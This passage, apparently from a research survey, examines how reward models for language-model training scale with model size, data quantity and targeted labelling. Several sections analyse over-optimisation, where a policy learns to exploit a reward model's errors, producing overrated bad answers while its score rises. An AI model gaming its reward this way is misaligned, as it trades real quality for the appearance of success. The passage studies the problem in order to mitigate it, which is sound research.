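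The source of the comparisons mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several websites. It scored 69.0% on RewardBench after training on Quora, 77.0% after Reddit and 84.4% after StackExchange. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, even though RewardBench also covers chat and safety. This is strong evidence that preferences learned on one subject can carry over to others. It is also encouraging for rare prompts, but only those that call for the same kind of judgement as common ones.

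Forum votes can also partly replace commissioned labels. In tests on computer code, training the 72-billion-parameter model on forum votes first raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% when it was then trained on 7,000 comparisons. With 800,000 comparisons, forum training raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

#### Quantity against quality

Liu and colleagues gathered public comparisons from more than 40 sources. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million comparisons as they were did not improve on a model trained only on the small initial set. After the researchers removed or corrected doubtful labels, each addition improved the model, and about 290,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open one.

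The correction process combined people and language models in eight rounds. In each round, people checked some comparisons and the researchers tested the current reward model against those labels. For each checked comparison, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool, and language models labelled them with the human labels as examples. The number retrieved depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice:

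$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8\,(1 - p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A comparison that the reward model got wrong added eight similar comparisons, a comparison with $p$ = 0.6 added four, and a comparison with $p$ = 0.95 added one. New labels were therefore concentrated where the reward model was weak.

This resembles targeted human feedback, but the published experiments don't show how much the targeting contributed, because none tests comparisons chosen to target the reward model's errors against the same number chosen at random. They instead test ways of labelling a randomly chosen set of extra comparisons. Filtering the set with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Showing those models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points, while having people check the set raised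 the score by 2.3 points.

How carefully people labelled the data mattered as much as their involvement. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between similar batches of data. When annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. When they followed the full procedure, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming tasks, the gain was 3.2 points. A human label on a specialised prompt may therefore be worth little unless the annotator can check the answers, and checking makes each label more expensive.

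#### More prompts or more answers

A developer with a fixed budget can spread it over many prompts or collect many answers to a few. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in *Does RLHF Scale?* with 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. The smallest dataset in each series had 55,000 training items.

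Each reward model was judged by best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. For the same number of training items, reward models trained on more questions consistently selected better answers than those trained on more solutions per question. The difference was larger with 64 answers to choose from than with four. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

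Covering a wider range of prompts, which Chaudhari and colleagues call context coverage, helped more than covering a wider range of responses, which they call output coverage. This favours labelling responses to unfamiliar prompts, since a wider range of prompts is more likely to include rare ones. But the questions were all mathematical, with right or wrong solutions, so the experiment didn't involve human taste. It also didn't measure rare kinds of question separately.

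Hou and colleagues also found that specialised labels didn't reliably help outside the subject they covered. They trained some reward models with a software-generated label for every step of a mathematical solution, and others with one label for each solution. The models trained with step labels chose better mathematical answers at every size. On programming, step labels helped at 9 billion parameters and hurt at 32 billion, while on science questions the effects were reversed.

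### Reasoning before the judgement

An ordinary reward model outputs a score directly, while a generative reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict and can reason in writing first. Larger language models usually reason better, so increasing a reward model's size might help more when it can reason before giving its verdict.

Chen and colleagues built reward models of this kind in three sizes. Each model first classifies a prompt as problem-solving or ordinary conversation. For problem-solving, it generates its own solution before comparing the two answers. For conversation, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them. The researchers taught the models this routine by training them to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred answer and −1 for choosing the other.

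One series of reward models starts from ordinary Qwen 2.5 models, and another starts from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Starting model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen 2.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

In both series, each increase in size improved the average, and training improved the larger models more. Chen and colleagues say this supports a scaling law, but their straight line covers only three model sizes. The better of the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models only matched InternLM2's ordinary reward model of the same size.

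An experiment at 32 billion parameters isolates the effect of reasoning better. When Chen and colleagues trained the same language model on the same comparisons to give only a verdict, it averaged 77.4%. A version that first imitated the written judgements and then learned to give only verdicts averaged 77.8%, and the full reasoning model averaged 81.2%. Nearly all of the reasoning model's advantage came from RM-Bench and from RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. On RewardBench, the three models scored within half a point of one another.

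The researchers also trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter model with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgement, and accuracy rose with the limit. Longer reasoning adds computation to every judgement without enlarging the network.

In principle, reasoning should be especially useful for rare prompts, because a model can work out what an unusual request requires instead of relying on its resemblance to training comparisons. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Their model sensibly gave accuracy the highest weight. It then preferred the answer with explanations, partly because the other answer listed vision loss, which the model judged untypical. That judgement is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight.

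### Whether better judges train better policies

Developers mainly want reward models for training policies, and benchmark accuracy only imperfectly predicts how well a reward model will do this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of its time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training. *RewardBench 2* tried to improve on the original benchmark by using new prompts written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and its scores correlate strongly with results in later use.

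Hou and colleagues tested the effect of size on policies directly. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, of which about 40% was general conversation and the rest mathematics and code. Each reward model then trained a copy of the same 9-billion-parameter policy. These are the policy's scores when it wrote four answers to each prompt during training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

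| Policy's score, % | Before training | With the 9B reward model | With the 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

The larger reward model added another 1.2 points on average, but only 0.6 points with 16 answers to each prompt. A second algorithm, GRPO, gave similar advantages of 1.6 and 0.8 points. On AlignBench, a test of general answer quality, policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had fitted the noise in people's preferences more closely.

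Best-of-N selection improved results much more than policy training did. The reward models could score good answers highly when the policy produced them, but training only partly taught the policy to produce such answers. Larger policies also benefited less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. These results date from December 2024 and compare only two reward model sizes for the same policy.

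#### Size and accuracy can part ways

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found larger benefits from size, and also a conflict between accuracy and usefulness. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy, which repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt and learned to make the one the judge chose more likely and the other less likely.

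A larger judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold reward, because asking people to rate every stage of every policy would have been impractical. It was trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories and matched 79% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen. The smaller judges were trained on its choices. Raychev and colleagues then used the larger judge to compare the policies' stories and converted the results into chess-style Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins.

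According to a formula fitted to the results, doubling the judge's size raised the policy's rating by 136 points if the judge answered at once and by 116 if it reasoned first. A 136-point lead corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons. Judges much larger than the policy still helped. When the judge answered at once, increasing its size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's highest rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among the judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

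On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered immediately trained policies with higher peak ratings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points. Similarly, extra training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

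One possible reason is that accuracy counts errors without showing which ones do damage. Let $\Delta$ measure how far training has moved the policy towards the better of two stories and away from the worse one. The policy's loss on the pair depends on whether the judge picks the right story:

$$\ell_{\text{right}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \ell_{\text{wrong}} = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

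Here $\beta$ is the setting that keeps the policy near its starting point. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla\ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

How much a wrong verdict shifts the update therefore depends on the pair. Two equally accurate judges can train very different policies if they make mistakes on different pairs. The policy's stories also change during training, and a judge's accuracy on human-written stories may not carry over to them. Raychev and colleagues offer this explanation but haven't tested it.

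The ranking of the judges depends on the 32-billion-parameter model that rated the policies. Like the judges that ranked highest, this model was trained to answer without reasoning first, and it comes from the same model family. A different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42 of them, which is too close to half to show which kind of judge is better. The reasoning judges were also trained by a different method, so reasoning itself may not explain their lower ranking. The study covers only creative writing and includes one training run for each setting.

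A high average rating could also hide a loss of variety, because it doesn't show whether a policy has stopped writing the less common kinds of story. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line.

### What these measurements show about rare prompts

These studies of size don't sort their test prompts by how often people send them, so they can't show how the effect of model size on a reward model's accuracy varies with prompt frequency. However, some of their breakdowns separate typical comparisons from exceptions.

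Wang and colleagues split their held-out forum pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Longer answers won more often. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of the pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Accuracy on the more common kind of pair then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the rarer kind rose by a similar amount each time the data doubled.

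The models must have learned other ways to tell the answers apart, because if they had only stopped favouring long answers, they would have lost accuracy on the majority of pairs, in which the longer answer wins. This fits the earlier analysis of gradients, in which exceptions have more influence once a model predicts the common cases well. But the 15 million pairs include many in which the shorter answer wins, so the result is weak evidence about a behaviour that only a handful of comparisons cover.

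On RM-Bench, the Qwen3 reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.6 points higher than the one with 0.6 billion when style favoured the better answer, and 15.3 points higher when style favoured the worse one. As in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, larger models improved mostly where the smaller ones were weak. This is evidence against the idea that scale mainly improves easy, typical cases, although a misleading style isn't the same as a rare prompt.

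Prompts with specific instructions are closer to unusual requests, since the right answer depends on a requirement that most prompts don't include. Reward models in two separate families improved slowly with size on such prompts. The Qwen3 reward models gained nine points on RewardBench 2's precise instruction following category from a thirteenfold increase in size. Even the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model scored only 41.9% in that category. On a different test, Wang and colleagues' models gained between 0.4 and 2.2 points from a tenfold increase in size.

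Even here, better results didn't require more parameters. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 66.2% after training on the same comparisons as the Qwen3 models. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters both scored 45.6%, so all of the improvement came between 3 and 8 billion. Some of it may be due to the smaller models coming from a slightly different release, Llama 3.2.

Size helped more with specialised knowledge. The gain of up to 11 points on MMLU-Pro was on university-level subjects, which few everyday prompts require. On the knowledge section of JudgeBench, the smallest Qwen3 reward model scored 62.3% and the largest 70.1%. Both tests are difficult, but many of their questions concern well-documented facts, so the results don't show how much size helps with obscure ones.

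The most direct evidence on how frequency affects reward models comes from comparing languages, because prompts in languages with few speakers online are rare in most datasets. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found a significant gap between English and the others. Accuracy was higher in languages with more available text and data, and when the test's translations were better, so part of the gap may reflect the test itself. The correlation supports the view that reward models are weaker on rare inputs, but it can't show whether a larger model would narrow the gap, or whether a few thousand comparisons in each language would do so at lower cost.

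The Skywork models would suit a direct test of how model size affects accuracy on rare prompts. Researchers would have to count how many of the 26 million training comparisons resemble each test prompt, then plot accuracy against that count for each model size. To detect a five-point difference between two models that are right about 70% of the time, they would need up to about 670 test comparisons at each level of rarity, and they would have to search for the rare ones.

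## What happens when a policy is trained against a reward model's weak spots

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers that researchers collected in advance, but a policy in training generates its own answers and shifts towards whatever scores highest. An error in the reward model that is too rare to affect benchmark accuracy may then determine what the policy generates.

### Picking the best of n answers

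Best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks one of $n$ answers, involves no training, so the effect of an error is easy to calculate.

Suppose a reward model ranks every answer to a prompt correctly, except for one bad answer that it scores above all the others. The policy gives this answer once in 1,000 samples. Best-of-n selection picks it whenever it appears among the $n$ answers, which happens with probability $1 - (1 - 1/1000)^n$. In the table, the true quality of the other answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the overrated answer has a quality of −3.

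| n | Chance of picking the overrated answer | Average true quality | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.71 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 | 8.21 |

This reward model correctly ranks 99.8% of random pairs of the policy's answers. Its errors hardly matter when it picks from ten answers, but when it picks from 1,000, the result is worse than taking the policy's first answer.

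The last column is the usual formula for the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

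The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that when some do, the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence. In the example, this limit is 8.21 at $n$ = 10,000, but even a policy that always gives the overrated answer has a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.91.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty is

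$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

If the overrated answer scores three points higher than the others, which all score the same, the policy gives it 2% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 29% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.25$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Both are in the exponent, so weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ amplifies both. The paper constructs a case in which training makes acceptable answers less frequent, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

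A reward model probably overrates more answers to a rare prompt than to a common one, because fewer comparisons constrain their scores. Liu attributes such errors to specialised circuits, but their cause doesn't change the calculation.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation using InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning.

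With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is no longer the strength of the KL penalty. A higher $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a higher $\beta$ means over-optimisation sets in sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

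With both methods, $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically as the number of reward model parameters grew. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, so larger reward models helped mainly by delaying and reducing the decline. The researchers attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, a reward model may learn from typical answers that longer is better, and then overrate answers far longer than any it trained on. If that is right, scale repairs weak spots, but each equal reduction in $\beta$ requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor.

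More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other findings. The threshold applies to the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a rare kind of prompt needs.

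Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty let the policy reach a higher score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

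These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers, an answer about a tornado from 100, and an answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold reward model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge, so it can be wrong too. The experiment measures only the errors that the smaller models add, not the gold model's own errors about what people want.

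Fresh comparisons during training could reduce over-optimisation, because they cover the answers that the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\big)$$

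The new labels add $\beta d \log k$, so they help most when over-optimisation is severe and the policy has moved far. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because otherwise enough rounds would give unlimited reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

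### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They conclude that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

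In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. People compare $M$ pairs, and the policy uses the labels to pick an answer that suits the prompt. Its gain $\Delta$ is the average gold reward of its choices minus that of a policy that knows nothing about the rewards. However the policy uses the labels,

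$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, a standard inequality gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \qquad \text{for every } t > 0$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which at most about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer. So the policy can't do better than choose the best of about $2pM$ random draws from a normal distribution, and the expected value of the best draw grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

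A policy can come close to this limit. People can completely rank $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair. The policy then randomly picks about $e^K$ of the ranked answers that suit the prompt and gives the best one. For a fixed $p$ and large $K$ and $M$, this policy falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$.

If $K$ is large enough not to matter, and ignoring the constants, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

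$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}} \approx 1.25$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 therefore increases the gain by about 25%. To double the gain, a developer would need 81 trillion comparisons, which is 3,000 to the fourth power.

#### The test

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold reward, and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection and compared 300 pairs of answers to each. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model reached.

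For the smallest reward model, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain. The same kind of fit with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, with $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and with $M$ 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the number of random comparisons, but weak evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger reward models when the labels had no errors. The gain also grew slowly when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold reward's preference.

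The measured gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best $n$, which a developer can't do. They also added only prompts of the usual kind, so the results don't show what the same number of comparisons would achieve if concentrated on weak spots.

#### Choosing pairs without knowing what will matter

The theory assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing which answers will suit the prompt or which are good. Targeted human feedback drops this assumption, and the proof suggests how much that could help. If collectors know which answers suit a rare kind of prompt, but not how good they are, every comparison is relevant and the data limit becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2M)}$, without the factor $p$. When $p$ is 1 in 50,000, 200 targeted comparisons give the same limit, 3.46$\sigma$, as 10 million untargeted ones. This 50,000-fold ratio is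 the same as in the earlier count of random comparisons.

The benefit of more targeted comparisons of this kind again grows only logarithmically. Collectors can get past this limit if they know how to find or write unusually good answers, because the answers are then no longer random draws. Like the earlier count, this calculation exaggerates the advantage of targeting because it ignores how reward models generalize from other comparisons, as they did to the 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave how to choose comparisons, as well as tests on human preferences and policy training, to future work.

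### When a KL penalty doesn't contain the errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to contain a reward model's errors when these are heavy-tailed. "Heavy-tailed" describes the size of the errors and has nothing to do with how rare a prompt is. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential function:

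$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\,P(X > x) = \infty \qquad \text{for every } a > 0$$

The proof constructs a policy that scores above some high threshold $s$ with probability $c/s$ and otherwise behaves like the original policy. These high-scoring answers add at least about $c$ to its average score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence from the original policy towards zero.

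The table shows this for $c = 10$, first for heavy-tailed scores that exceed $s$ with probability $s^{-3}$, and then for light-tailed scores that exceed $s$ with probability $e^{-s}$.

| Threshold s | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

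In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy gives an extremely overrated answer once in 100,000 samples. Its average score rises by about 15 points, while its true quality and KL divergence hardly change. With light-tailed scores, a gain of about ten points requires a KL divergence of about ten at any threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases true quality without limit. It therefore matters which kind of error real reward models make.

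The researchers used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. However, they couldn't search all possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently. Training may not produce the policies in the proof, and a developer can rule them out by capping the score.

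The light-tailed result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who observed over-optimisation in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the results differ because the errors in ordinary reward models depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact except on mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean, where its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre answer than from an excellent one. So even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores may go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

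One response is to replace the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence of order $a > 1$:

$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{a-1}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{a}\,\right]$$

The Rényi divergence penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 18.4 as the threshold goes from 100 to a million, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The best policy under a Rényi limit gives each answer a weight that grows as a power of its score above some cut-off, instead of exponentially. The paper proves that the average score is bounded at a fixed Rényi divergence if the chance of a score above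 $x$ falls at least as fast as $\exp(-x^b)$ for some $b > 0$, up to constants. Under the same condition, best-of-n selection also raises the score only slowly as $n$ grows.

In the experiments, this penalty kept the training score closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. But ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so the researchers had to create heavy tails by raising the scores to a high power or using text designed to attack the reward model. Heavy-tailed error could therefore cause over-optimisation, but the experiments don't establish that it does in ordinary reward models. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for policies with a KL penalty and an imperfect reward, but only under the assumption that the noise is light-tailed.

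### Mistakes among the highest-scoring answers

If a policy gives mostly high-scoring answers, errors in their ranking should do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They rank the starting policy's answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the reward model's score depends only on true quality. Let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the answer to which the reward model gives rank $u$. The trained policy's chance of beating a random answer from the starting policy is then

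$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the most weight to the answers that the reward model ranks highest. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so different mistakes are comparable at the same divergence. The table applies the formula at KL divergences of 1.3 and 3.6, which are close to those of best-of-10 and best-of-100 selection.

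| Reward model's mistake | Accuracy on random pairs | Win rate at KL 1.3 | Win rate at KL 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Ranks the best 10% in reverse order | 99% | 89% | 91% |
| Ranks the worst 90% in reverse order | 19% | 64% | 99% |
| Ranks the worst 1% above all others | 98% | 81% | 37% |

The first three rows illustrate the paper's argument. Under strong optimisation, a reward model that gets 81% of pairs wrong still produces an almost perfect policy, because it ranks the top answers correctly. This may help explain why Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges sometimes produced worse policies.

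The last row shows a limit to the paper's conclusion that ranking the high-quality answers accurately is enough. This reward model ranks the good answers correctly, but it also places a few terrible ones above them, and the policy learns to produce those. A reward model therefore also needs training on comparisons between excellent answers and bad answers that it scores as excellent.

Because the policy rarely writes excellent answers, Zhang and colleagues took excellent answers from stronger models. They didn't train an ordinary reward model on these answers, because it might learn superficial features of the stronger models' style. Adding 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 from the policy didn't help an ordinary reward model in their tests, although other researchers have succeeded with much larger collections.

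Instead, they used a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then repeatedly compared the two highest-scoring candidate answers and added criteria that told them apart. For one medical prompt, two good answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. A smaller model checked the policy's answers against the criteria during training.

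The policies started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged their answers better than those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses answers from several strong models.

| Win rate, % | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
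| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

The second and third rows use the same number of pairs, so the advantage of three to four points comes from which answers GPT-4.1 compared. On a second set of general prompts, the advantage was only 0.3 points. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single refinement peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics held their gains much longer.

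The rubrics also became more accurate on pairs of high-quality answers, from 40.3% initially to 49.2% with four great pairs. These figures count ties as errors, so a value below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The diverse rubrics were slightly less accurate on these pairs, at 47.9%, but the policies trained with them were better.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which probably favours the refined rubrics. Scores also improved on two professional benchmarks that rely on experts' criteria, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. These results support choosing comparisons from the region where the policy will search. But the distinctions came from a language model, and the experiment doesn't show whether people could draw them equally well or at what cost. The prompts were also ordinary for their fields, so the gains concern the high-reward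 tail rather than rare prompts.

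## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that people choose comparisons without knowing which ones will be useful. In active selection, an algorithm searches a pool of unlabelled comparisons for those the reward model should learn most from, and people label them. A rare prompt can then receive far more labels than its share of the pool, provided the algorithm detects that the reward model has learned little about it.

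### Labelling the most uncertain comparison first

Das and colleagues designed an algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, to avoid the failure in their example, where random sampling almost always misses the one unusual prompt. It assumes that the network's features are fixed and that the reward is linear in them, so training only has to find the parameters $\theta$ of the last layer. The algorithm repeats four steps:

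1. Fit $\theta$ to the labels collected so far by minimising the log-loss.
2. For every prompt in the pool and every pair of answers to it, calculate how uncertain the difference in reward is.
3. Ask a person to compare the pair with the highest uncertainty.
4. Add the new label to the data and start again.

After $T$ labels, the algorithm averages the estimates of $\theta$ from all the rounds. The final policy gives each prompt the answer that scores highest under this average.

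The uncertainty of a pair of answers is

$$b(x, y, y') = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \sigma'(z_s \cdot \hat\theta)\; z_s z_s^{\top}$$

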